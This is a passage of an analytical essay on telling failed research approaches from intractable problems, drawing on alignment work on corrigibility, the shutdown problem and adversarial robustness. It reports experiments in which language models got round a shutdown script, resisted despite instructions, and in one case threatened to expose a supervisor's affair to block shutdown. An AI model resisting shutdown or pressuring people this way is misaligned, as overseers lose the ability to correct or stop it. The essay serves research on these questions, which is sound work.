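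Cotton-Barratt tried this on 100 imaginary problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, with effort split equally among all the unsolved ones. The first 200 units of effort solved 16 problems, and 1,000 units solved 58. An extra unit at 1,000 was worth about a quarter of what it had been worth at 200. If returns had been exactly logarithmic, it would have been worth a fifth.

Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. But it may break down at the beginning and end of a field, and returns in young fields may be better than logarithmic.

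If alignment is such a field, a direction with many parts should produce some partial results early. A direction with none of its parts solved after 100 researcher-years is less promising than the all-or-nothing calculation implies. Partial results are not always reassuring, though, because one sub-question may contain almost all of the difficulty, and a group can solve nine others without getting much closer to solving the whole problem.

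How to read early failure also depends on whether a problem has several necessary parts. Davidson compares a model in which AGI takes a single achievement with models in which it takes several independent ones, and gives each model about a 25 percent chance of success within a century. When several parts are necessary, the chance of finishing starts very low, climbs, and overtakes the single-achievement model after 25 to 50 years. Failure to finish in the first decade is then almost no evidence that the problem is intractable.

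Researchers often also know that a solution is not close. The formula gives another $100 spent on fusion today a small chance of producing a working reactor tonight, which nobody believes. Suppose the group is sure that nothing will work within the next 50 researcher-years but is otherwise as ignorant as before. Its chance of success in the next doubling falls from 15 percent to 7 percent. Its chance over the next two doublings combined falls proportionally less, from 30 percent to 23 percent. Cotton-Barratt argues that such knowledge has little effect on the long-run value of extra work, which seems right when there is plenty of time. It matters much more to a group with a deadline, which needs to succeed in the near term.

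The invented group might get round this by borrowing an approach from Fallenstein and Mennen, who predict when researchers will first see a clear path to the goal and leave out the time needed to follow it. The group could define *D* as the effort needed to find a credible plan, and then estimate the remaining work separately.

### Whether problems differ much in tractability

If effort has logarithmic returns, soluble problems may differ much less in tractability than people tend to assume. The argument, popular among people who compare charitable causes, starts from a baseline problem with a 10 percent chance of being solved when the effort on it doubles. A problem ten times as tractable would be nearly certain to be solved by one doubling, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present effort, to reach a 10 percent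 chance, and most soluble problems should be easier than that. So nearly all soluble problems fall within a factor of ten of the baseline, a range of about a hundredfold from least to most tractable.

Cotton-Barratt came to a related view by estimating the value of research on nuclear fusion. The estimate for each extra dollar was

value = *p* × *B* / (*R* × ln(*y*/*z*))

where *B* is the yearly benefit of a solution, *R* is current yearly spending, and *p* is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from *z* to *y*. Cotton-Barratt assumed a benefit of $1,000 billion, spending of $5 billion, and an even chance of success by the time people had spent a hundred times as much as they had so far. Each extra dollar then comes out as worth about $22. If the even chance came only at ten thousand times, the figure would still be about $11. A hundredfold error about the remaining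 effort merely halves the answer.

For the invented group, this means that years of failure alone don't show that its direction is hundreds of times less tractable than the alternatives. Someone who believes that needs a more specific reason, such as that the problem is impossible, that there is no plan of attack, or that the returns are not logarithmic.

Replies to the argument focused on those exceptions, which are not rare. When covid appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because delivering doses to billions of people costs far more, but increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a great difference. People who know this much about a problem's structure should use that knowledge, since logarithmic returns are only a default assumption for people who lack it. Another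 reply was that a very neglected problem may have no organisations able to use new money, or may be neglected because people looked at it and saw no way to make progress.

The most relevant exchange for alignment was about a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem without success. The chance of solving it in the next 100 hours seems to be at least 1 percent if the student can read new papers and learn new methods, since one of them might contain the trick. A student who has tried every available tool and cannot get more may reasonably put the chance lower.

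How far failure should lower the estimate for an alignment direction depends on the direction's recent history. If each year's work brings in new ideas, the logarithmic default is fair. If the group keeps trying the same few ideas, its nominal effort is doubling but its effective effort isn't, so no formula based on effective effort will justify optimism. Work in a neighbouring field could still supply a plan of attack to a direction that lacks one, but that route is indirect and uncertain.

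### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Supporters of logarithmic returns also cite records of when mathematical conjectures were posed and settled. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal) found that the share of conjectures listed on Wikipedia that were still open fell almost exponentially, with half settled after 117 years. This means a conjecture has about a 0.6 percent chance of being settled each year, regardless of its age. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studied 144 conjectures, 60 of them settled, and estimated the chance at about 1 percent a year.

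The usual explanation for why the chance per year doesn't fall with failure here is that the number of mathematicians has grown exponentially. If total effort grows by 2 percent a year, roughly the rate Hisano and Sornette use, it doubles every 35 years. The two yearly rates then imply a 19 to 29 percent chance per doubling, so the invented group's 15 percent looks reasonable.

However, the data are a weak test. A constant yearly chance would also appear if extra mathematicians made no difference. Hisano and Sornette warn that population growth essentially hides the true distribution, and found several other curves that fitted about as well as the exponential.

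The records also lack evidence where it would be most useful, on conjectures that were settled early. Logarithmic returns predict many early solutions, because total effort on a new conjecture doubles quickly, from one year's work to two and then to four. But a conjecture settled within a few years seldom becomes famous enough for a list. Hisano and Sornette suspect that the records leave out many conjectures settled within a few years or decades.

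A fairer test would start with a list of open problems and track how many are later solved. Measure is unceasing's *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs* (2023) does this with 206 open conjectures. Laplace's rule, applied to each conjecture's age in years, predicts that mathematicians will settle between 6 and 16 of them within three years and between 11 and 24 within five. Bergal's rate would imply only about four within three years and six within five, so the experiment could in principle show which prediction is more accurate.

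AI has since complicated any such comparison. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Months earlier, another DeepMind team had evaluated 700 problems listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. Many of these questions had stood for decades, but their age was a poor guide to how much effort had failed, because some had received little attention and a few were not open at all.

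AI agents can also double the total effort several times in a short period. If they added 300 effective researcher-years to the 100 already put into the invented direction, the total would double twice, with a combined 30 percent chance of success if the problem is soluble. A team of ten people would need thirty years to do as much. If the agents failed as well, the group would have learned far more about the problem's difficulty than from another year of its own work, provided that the 300 years really were effective.

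## Telling a failed approach from an intractable problem

The calculation so far ignores whether the invented group spent its 100 researcher-years on one approach or ten, which makes a large difference. Years of failure on one approach mostly discredit that approach, while failures on several unrelated approaches are better evidence that the problem itself is hard. Wu's model quantifies this difference for a solver who is unsure about both the approach and the problem.

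### How one failure bears on two questions

The solver in the model starts with no approaches and can come up with a new one at any time for a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others. Only work on a valid approach can succeed. It may do so at any moment, at a higher rate if the problem is easy than if it is hard.

In one of Wu's illustrations, each approach has an even chance of being valid and the problem has an even chance of being hard. A valid approach succeeds at a rate of 2 per unit of effort on an easy problem and 1 on a hard one. The chance that an approach produces nothing in its first *K* units of effort is therefore

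chance of no success = 1/2 + 1/2 × e^(−rate × *K*)

The probability that an approach has not yet succeeded is the 0.5 chance that it is flawed plus the chance that it is valid but hasn't worked yet. After one unit of effort, this total is 0.684 on a hard problem and 0.568 on an easy one.

Suppose approach 1 fails for one unit. Bayes' rule then gives

chance that the problem is hard = 0.684 / (0.684 + 0.568) = 54.6 percent

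chance that approach 1 is valid = (0.184 + 0.068) / (0.684 + 0.568) = 20.1 percent

Here 0.184 and 0.068 are the chances that the approach is valid and has failed anyway, on a hard and an easy problem respectively.

The solver now puts one unit into approach 2, which fails too. The chance that the problem is hard rises to 59.2 percent. The chance that approach 1 is valid also rises, to 20.8 percent, although nobody has worked on it further. Even a valid approach often goes a whole unit without success on a hard problem, so the failure of approach 1 is now slightly weaker evidence against it.

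That recovery is tiny. The expected success rate of approach 1 stays at about 0.26 per unit, while that of a new approach falls from 0.73 to 0.70 because the problem looks harder. A new approach still looks much better than an old one, and the solver returns to old ones only because finding a new one takes effort.

A solver who knew how difficult the problem was would do best to give every approach the same amount of effort and permanently drop any that hadn't worked by then. That amount is larger when new approaches take more effort to find, and smaller when valid approaches succeed quickly. When the difficulty is unknown, the right amount of effort per approach grows with the number of approaches tried, because each failure makes the problem look harder and harder problems warrant more effort per approach. The solver therefore returns to the approaches dropped earlier and brings each up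 to the new amount before looking for another.

Wu works through an example in which three quarters of approaches are valid. The solver works on approach 1 until time 1.06 and on approach 2 until 2.12, then on both together until 2.25 before starting a third. Returning to the first two takes up about 6 percent of the time to that point. This is a modest argument for going back to earlier approaches, and it is stronger in a field like alignment, where a really new approach may take years to develop.

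If "hard" means unsolvable, the solver stops generating approaches after a finite number and spends any further effort on the ones already found. If it means slow to solve, the solver keeps looking for new ones indefinitely. With the same even chances as before, failure on a single approach, however long it lasts, can never raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable above 67 percent, because the approach might have been flawed. Failure on two approaches can raise it to 80 percent.

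The partial recovery of old approaches also depends on what makes a problem hard. Suppose valid approaches succeed at a rate of 1 on any problem, but half of all approaches are valid on an easy problem and only a quarter on a hard one. After one unit of failed effort on approach 1, the chance that it is valid is 18.1 percent. After a unit of failed effort on approach 2 as well, that chance falls to 17.3 percent, because the second failure makes it more likely that valid approaches are rare. Wu extends the main result to other kinds of difficulty, but assumes that a harder problem deserves more effort per approach before the solver moves on. Alignment problems could easily be hard in either way, and a group that cites its failures as a reason for patience should say which kind of difficulty it means.

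In practice, some approaches are also more promising than others, and people tend to try the best ones first. Wu notes that this can be a reason to revisit old approaches even when the difficulty is known, because the untried ones keep getting worse.

### The same effort spread over different approaches

If one unit of effort in Wu's illustration stands for ten researcher-years, the group working on the invented direction has used ten units. The conclusion depends on how the group divided them.

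| How the group spent 100 researcher-years | Chance that the problem is hard | Chance that any one of its approaches is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 approach, 100 years | 50.0% | under 0.01% |
| 2 approaches, 50 years each | 50.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 approaches, 25 years each | 57% | 5% |
| 10 approaches, 10 years each | 87% | 25% |

In the top row, the group has learned that its approach is almost certainly flawed, but not whether the problem is hard. A valid approach would have succeeded long ago even on a hard problem, and a flawed one would fail even on an easy problem. In the bottom row, each approach has failed for a moderate time, and they are much more likely to all fail if the problem is hard than if it is easy.

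The scale is arbitrary, and "hard" here means only that valid approaches take twice as long. So the 87 percent in the bottom row is a reason to give each approach more time rather than to stop, and a quarter of the approaches may still be good.

But the bottom row should also make the group suspicious. If the ten approaches were independent, and each had an even chance of being valid, the chance that all ten would fail was 1.3 percent. If they all relied on one assumption, so that they were valid or flawed together, it was 50 percent. A group that initially put the probability of a shared assumption at 10 percent should now put it at 81 percent. Valid approaches might instead be much rarer than the group supposed. The group can't tell which explanation is right from the record of failures alone, so someone has to read the projects.

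### Whether the approaches shared an assumption

A group can check this by writing down what would have to be true for each approach to work. Suppose eight of its ten approaches need a person to recognise a correct answer on sight. If that is impossible for the answers that matter, all eight fail together, and the group has in effect tried only three approaches, one for 80 researcher-years and two for ten each. The chance that the problem is hard then drops from 87 percent to 59 percent.

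Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made a comparison of this kind for seven alignment techniques. They asked which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. Three of the techniques train a model on judgments of its outputs:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people supply the judgments
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model supplies them, guided by written principles
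- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model

These three approaches have separate literatures, but in Dung and Mai's analysis they share five of the seven weaknesses, and the second and third have exactly the same six. All three fit into the standard way of training language models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing one. If they all broke down on tasks that nobody could judge, a critic should count that as one failed assumption rather than three failed approaches.

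Dung and Mai examined how much protection several techniques provide when used together. Ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but if their failures always coincided, using all ten would be no better than using one. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it relies more on their reading of the literature than on experiments. But it takes little work to repeat for a single research direction, and it points to the approaches that would be most informative to try next. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, has only two of the five shared weaknesses and doesn't depend on anyone judging the model's answers.

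*Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, an essay from the alignment start-up Conjecture, makes a similar case for variety. It argues that any one angle on a problem yields less and less new evidence, so a field needs researchers who are good at different angles. The essay doesn't back any existing proposal, but it describes many of the failures as useful because each captured some part of the problem. One commenter agreed but warned that deliberately pushing for variety can produce "wacky approaches" from people who stopped thinking carefully too early. Another objected that alignment researchers have to solve one particular problem, so it doesn't help them much that bad ideas have often proved useful for something else. For the invented group, an eleventh approach is worth most if it drops the assumption the others shared and still has a plausible route to a solution.

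### Where the approaches failed, and why

If approaches with different assumptions all get stuck at the same step, the difficulty probably comes from the problem itself and not from the approaches. If they get stuck at different steps, the approaches may just be incomplete, and some might fill the gaps in others.

Attempts to build *corrigible* systems, meaning ones that let people correct them and switch them off, look more like the second case. Nayebi (2025) reviews several in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, and each has a different serious gap. Some methods remove part of a system's incentive to resist shutdown, but do nothing to keep it honest or to make any successors it builds obey too. Training on human or AI feedback combines every norm into one score, which doesn't guarantee that obedience will take priority when it conflicts with the task. Work based on causal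 diagrams is more precise about incentives, but assumes that the designer already has an explicit account of what people value.

Knowing why an approach failed is more useful than knowing where it failed. A good explanation identifies the cause of the failure and predicts what will happen if someone removes it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) recounts an experiment that shows how much difference such an explanation can make. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models got round the script between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

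The obvious remedy, telling the models to allow the shutdown, cut the rate of resistance to 0 percent in OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 percent in its o3, but only to 72 percent in xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when the instructions made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Without an explanation, this looks like a drive to keep running that instructions can't fully suppress.

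Google DeepMind's interpretability team then told three leading models explicitly that complying meant carrying on and requesting the next task, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original result, and that explanation covers only one way of wording a request.

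Confusion about how to comply doesn't explain every case of resistance to shutdown. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails about its own shutdown and threatened to expose a supervisor's affair unless he cancelled it. Declaring the shutdown problem solved because of the DeepMind result would be the same mistake as declaring it intractable because of the original experiment.

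A group can test how broadly an explanation for a failure applies by asking whether it predicts that an untried approach would fail too. "No person can check the answers" predicts trouble for any method that depends on checking, whereas "our detector had too little training data" predicts nothing about a detector that needs no training. Some proposed explanations of adversarial examples would cover whole families of defences. When a group gives up on its own agenda, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did, its verdict is much more useful to others if it comes with an explanation they can test.

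A group that can't explain why an approach failed should be more reluctant to conclude that the problem is intractable. The approach might have failed because of a bug, an unlucky choice of test or a weak team, none of which is evidence about the problem. Before the hypothetical group decides that its problem is intractable, it could spend two or three of its next researcher-years finding out why its best approach failed.

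### What an impossibility theorem adds

The strongest explanation of failure is a proof that success is impossible. One commenter on Conjecture's essay gave the example of fifth-degree polynomial equations. Mathematicians looked for a general formula that would solve them using arithmetic and roots, until the Abel–Ruffini theorem showed that none exists. The commenter thought a community that assumes its problem is solvable should have at least a few people trying to prove that it isn't.

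An impossibility theorem rules out every approach that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of, while a record of failure covers only the approaches people have tried. But the theorem doesn't rule out an approach that breaks one of its assumptions. For example, people still solve fifth-power equations every day by giving up the exact formula, which most purposes don't require, and using numerical methods that get as close to the answer as they like.

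The shutdown problem is a good example from alignment. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) defines it as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The paper's first theorem shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that can either leave the button alone or change the chance of a press will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers the opposite outcome.

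Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 0. The chance that someone presses its off button is 50 percent if it does nothing, 10 percent if it interferes and 90 percent if it invites a press. The expected values of these options are 5, 9 and 1, so the agent interferes.

If a designer makes the agent value staying on and being off equally, say at 10 each, then a slightly better task, worth 11, makes the agent prefer to stay on again. Thornley's second theorem suggests that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. The third shows that patient agents will sacrifice some value now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

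Unlike a series of failed experiments, these theorems apply to agents that nobody has built. But they hold only if the agent meets certain conditions. According to Thorstad, the conditions of the first theorem include that the agent's preferences are transitive, that they don't depend on which other options are available, that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it is indifferent to tampering with the button except for its consequences. To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, designers must be sure that it violates at least one condition of the theorems. Thornley therefore uses the conditions to guide the search for a solution. For each one, the designer asks whether it is feasible to train a useful agent that violates it, and whether the violation would help. A first look in 2024 found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

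A year later, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposed a candidate, which was to train agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. If shutdown comes at noon either way, such an agent prefers to do more of its task before then. It has no preference between a shutdown at noon and one at midnight, whatever it would achieve in each case. This is different from valuing them equally, because an agent that did so would prefer the midnight shutdown if it could then achieve slightly more. The agent therefore never has the kind of preference that leads to interference in the first theorem.

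The escape seems to be trainable, at least on a small scale. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. They scored each agent on *neutrality*, which is highest when the agent makes every possible game length equally likely, and on *usefulness*, the share of the available coins it collects given the game's length. On a test set, their agents were 11 or 18 percent more useful than ordinary ones, depending on the training algorithm. A language model they trained in a similar way reached the maximum score for usefulness and nearly the maximum for neutrality.

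Thorstad objects that this definition of usefulness hides how much the agent gives up. If a short game yields one coin and a long game yields 100, an agent that picks between them at random averages about 50, yet it gets a perfect usefulness score. An ordinary agent would press the button and collect 100. The loss has no upper limit, since the long game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. So there is a way around the theorem, but developers may not want to accept the loss.

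Thorstad prefers another response to the theorem. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to, because the command changes its preference. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. Thorstad concludes that the theorem alone does not show that it would be hard to stop an agent from causing a catastrophe. Showing this would require a further argument that the agent would be badly confused about what people want, or would barely care.

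This is a fair point about the theorem, but it only helps with agents that already care enough about what people want. Thornley wanted a shutdown button because it may be difficult to make agents care that much. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still respond to an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, who often disobeys, but "he will not eat me". We need experiments to find out whether this is true of future AI systems, because neither the theorem nor the example can settle it.

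Sometimes an assumption is false of the systems people care about. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) showed that agents in certain unfamiliar situations will probably avoid shutdown. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of goals that would have produced the best behaviour in training. Thorstad answers that modern systems carry lessons from one situation to another, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. If so, we learn little about those systems from the result, even though the mathematics is correct.

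Nayebi supplies a theorem and an escape in the same paper. The theorem concerns an agent that maximises a single reward in a world where shutdown earns nothing, some catastrophes earn a little, and tampering with the reward earns more than twice as much as anything else. No such reward can make the agent fully corrigible. Nayebi's alternative gives the agent five separate rewards and adds them up:

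total = *a* × deference + *b* × keeping the off switch working + *c* × truthfulness + *d* × caution + *e* × task

The weights fall steeply enough from *a* to *e* that no success at the task can make up for a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that, with these weights, the best policy in a one-round game is to wait for the human's decision. The agent obeys because obedience now adds more to its total reward than anything that competes with it. Having several rewards doesn't produce this result by itself, because they are still combined into a single number. A designer would still have to train a system to measure deference and truthfulness accurately in new situations, which the proof does not cover.

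Thornley's workaround relies on missing preferences, and Nayebi's relies on a strict ranking of goals. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for both, along with uncertainty about what people want. ("Non-Archimedean" means that no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for losing a higher-ranked one.) When several people trying to get around similar obstacles reach related answers, that is mild evidence that the answers are worth pursuing.

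Nayebi also proves that no procedure can determine, for every possible agent that an attacker has modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. The proof depends on covering all such agents over an unlimited time. Nayebi shows that a check over a limited number of steps is possible in a reasonable amount of computing time. A developer who can recheck a system every day may need only this limited check.

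## Adversarial robustness: thousands of papers and limited progress

Adversarial robustness is probably the best-documented long failure that alignment researchers can learn from. The field agreed on a standard task early, and a specialist can test a proposed solution within days. We can therefore see how far the best methods got and judge how much of the effort was sound.

### The standard task

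The task uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. An attacker who knows everything about the model may change each value by up to 8, about 3 percent of the range, which is usually too little for a person to notice. *Robust accuracy* is the share of the 10,000 test images that the model still classifies correctly.

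Attacks use the same mathematics as training. To train a network, a developer adjusts its parameters step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker adjusts the image instead, to increase the loss. On RobustBench, the field's public leaderboard, an ordinary network correctly classifies 94.8 percent of unaltered images and none of the attacked ones.

The main defence, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images. It looks for the parameters θ that minimise

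average over all images of [ the highest loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) for any allowed change δ ]

where *x* is an image and *y* its correct label. Nobody can find the highest loss exactly, so developers approximate it with a short attack, typically ten steps, on every training image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of each round at about nine times that of ordinary training.

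Since 2020 the standard test has been AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The score can still overstate robustness, because an attack adapted to a particular model may fool it more often. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, scored 75.3 percent under AutoAttack but 73.1 percent under a stronger test. RobustBench lists both figures, and the lower one is the better estimate.

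### Robust accuracy and the number of papers

The table below shows the best result on RobustBench and the number of papers on adversarial examples. Two of the counts come from talks by Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences. He gave *Recent Advances in Adversarial Machine Learning* in 2019 and *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* about five years later. Carlini also kept a list of papers until September 2025. Waseda University's *New pages* describes a continuation that uses a classifier trained on his list to find similar papers.

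| Year | Best robust accuracy so far | Papers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | |
| 2019 | 59.5% | over 1,000 (August) |
| 2020 | 65.9% | |
| 2021 | 66.6% | |
| 2022 | 66.6% | |
| 2023 | 71.1% | |
| 2024 | 73.7% | over 9,000 |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 13,697 (September) |
| 2026 | 73.7% | about 16,500 (September) |

RobustBench has no entries from after 2024, so the last two rows repeat that year's figure. Someone may have done better since then without submitting a model.

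In the later talk, Carlini told an audience of alignment researchers that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He said robust accuracy had plateaued instead of reaching about 90 percent by the time of the talk, as it had seemed on course to do when AutoAttack came out in 2020.

The figures broadly support him, although robust accuracy did keep rising. Because robust accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, the odds of a correct answer under attack make a fairer comparison than percentage points. Those odds were 0.8 to 1 in 2018, 1.9 to 1 in 2020 and 2.8 to 1 in 2024. At the pace of the first two years, they would have reached nearly 12 to 1 by 2024, equivalent to 92 percent robust accuracy. At the pace since 2020, robust accuracy would reach 90 percent in about 2037.

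Falling progress per paper doesn't by itself show that the problem is intractable. Between 2019 and 2024 the number of papers grew about ninefold, a little over three doublings, and the record rose by 14 points. That is 4 or 5 points per doubling, which is compatible with logarithmic returns. But at that rate, reaching 90 percent would take more than 100,000 papers in total.

### How many of the papers were serious attempts

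Counting papers overstates the effort even more here than in most fields, because so many of the defences did not make networks more robust. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving* (2020), Carlini recalls re-examining the defences published at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, with Anish Athalye and David Wagner. The vast majority had only made the loss so hard to optimise that standard attacks got stuck, and slightly modified attacks still worked. In 2020 Carlini and other colleagues broke thirteen more defences.

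RobustBench includes five defended models with robust accuracy below 8 percent, four of them below 2 percent, although all five do reasonably well on unmodified images.

Such failures continued after researchers had good tests. In his later talk, Carlini broke a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. When he ran the attack supplied with the paper, the model became more accurate, which strongly suggested that the test was faulty. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5 percent, compared with 92 percent on unmodified images.

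Other papers are not about the standard task. Waseda University lists 226 papers for August 2026 alone, most of them on other subjects, such as chatbots, robots, malware detectors and face recognition. Many describe new attacks. These may be good papers, but they are not failed attempts to make a CIFAR-10 classifier robust.

RobustBench provides a rough lower bound on the number of serious attempts. Its 98 defended models for this task come from about 70 papers. If each paper took two researcher-years, which is only a guess, the total is about 140. The true total must be higher, because the leaderboard omits abandoned projects and defences whose developers never submitted them. Still, it might be closer to the invented group's 100 researcher-years than to the many thousands that the field's full paper count suggests.

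Those attempts were also less varied than you might expect from their number. The leading models all depend on adversarial training, and the gains of 2023 and 2024 came largely from larger networks and more and better synthetic training images. The 2024 record-holder trained on 300 million synthetic images. So the top of the leaderboard mostly shows how far one approach can go. Researchers did try quite different ideas, and the failure of so many of them is some evidence that the problem itself is hard, though the evidence would be stronger if more of those ideas had been plausible.

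### What more computing power would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether adversarial training could solve the task if developers simply did more of it. They trained networks of eight sizes, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted several formulas to the results. With perfect synthetic images, two of these reduce to

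loss = *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, *E*, stays the same, so the loss levels off. Converted into robust accuracy, the predicted ceiling is about 90 percent.

The formulas were useful in practice. They implied that earlier teams had used networks too large for the amount of data. On the same training budget, a network with less than a third of the parameters of an earlier record-holder beat it by about 1 point. With a larger budget, the team reached 73.7 percent, which remains the highest figure on RobustBench.

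Much further progress by this route looks hopeless. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. Their best model took a little over 10^21, nearly a billion times less. In the terms used for the invented direction, this approach is possible but would take far more resources than it is worth. The estimate extrapolates a very long way from one family of networks and one style of training, and they conclude that the field needs better algorithms and architectures. The scaling of any new approach would have to be estimated separately.

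To find out why the curve levels off, the team looked at the 2,629 test images that had fooled its best network. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify them. The team assumed that people would get all the other images right, which put average human accuracy on the attacked test set at 90.5 percent, very close to the predicted ceiling. People had trouble with nearly a tenth of the images because the attack had changed what the images seemed to show.

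People sometimes misidentify images that are still recognisable, so the team also applied a stricter rule. It counted an image as still valid if one person recognised it with high confidence or at least two of the four participants got it right. By that rule, 727 images, or 7 percent of the test set, no longer fitted their labels. For about two fifths of these, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, so it makes little sense to mark the network down for it.

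How researchers posed the problem therefore explains only part of the apparent failure. Removing the 727 flawed images raises the network's score from 73.7 to 79.5 percent and the estimated human score from 90.5 to 96.5 percent, so the network remains about 17 points behind people. The flawed images help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but not why networks do so much worse than people.

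The human study was also very small, and its three participants all worked on the project. The attacks were designed to fool the network, and people might do worse on images designed to fool people.

### Rival explanations for the slow progress

One explanation for the limited progress is poor research practice. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) largely blames a narrow focus on benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation. Researchers kept proposing makeshift defences, and later tests showed that most of them didn't work, often using attacks that already existed when the defence came out.

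This accounts for much of the wasted effort, but not so well for the stalled record. If poor testing had been the main obstacle, progress should have sped up once AutoAttack made good testing easy. It slowed down instead. (Some researchers have since moved to language models, which could slow the record without the problem being any harder.)

A real barrier would explain the slowdown better. One candidate is the excess dimension Salvatore and colleagues found in the sets of images that networks assign to each class. In the most robust networks, the dimension was down to about 250, still far above that of natural images. Random samples from these sets usually looked like noise, but for the few classes with the lowest dimensions in the most robust networks, some samples were recognisable as dogs, horses or deer.

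They also worked out a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. As its dimension rises from low to full, the expected squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50, so an attacker has to move the image a much shorter distance. None of the 18 networks' developers had tried to reduce the dimension, so the lower values were a side effect of other training. Deliberately reducing it in a new network would test more directly whether the dimension causes the weakness or merely accompanies it.

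Recent work on larger photographs also suggests that robust networks still don't classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, each of which two robust classifiers labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people only about half the time.

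That result is less bad than it sounds, because two classifiers that always give opposite answers must average 50 percent, with one right whenever the other is wrong. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which give a fairer comparison, agreed with people's choices 67 percent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81 percent of the time. This gap is consistent with the idea that adversarial training makes networks resist small changes without teaching them to sort images as people do.

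A different explanation is that making models robust lowers their accuracy on unaltered images too much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on such images. On CIFAR-10, the robust models were on average 12 points less accurate than the best ordinary model and about 8 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they trailed the best ordinary model by 29 points.

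A company could reasonably refuse to accept that loss of accuracy, which would leave less money and interest for the research. Despite the trade-off, the best models have become both more robust and more accurate. The 2018 record-holder classified 87.1 percent of untouched images correctly, and the 2024 one 93.7 percent.

Finally, the problem may have been harder than necessary, as Carlini suggests. The task gives attackers complete access to the model and lets them alter any pixel, and many real attackers can do neither. The task is also too easy in one way, because real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to changing each colour value by at most 8 units. Rando and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient for real security.

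These explanations are compatible, but they account for different results. Weak testing explains most of the worthless papers, and the invalid images explain some of the shortfall from 100 percent. A real barrier is the best candidate explanation for the large remaining gap between networks and people, though the evidence for any particular barrier is still mostly correlational.

### From images to language models

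The field has largely moved on to language models, where the usual aim is to stop a model from producing harmful output however someone words the request. Rando and colleagues argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They warn that another decade of work may fail to produce meaningful progress.

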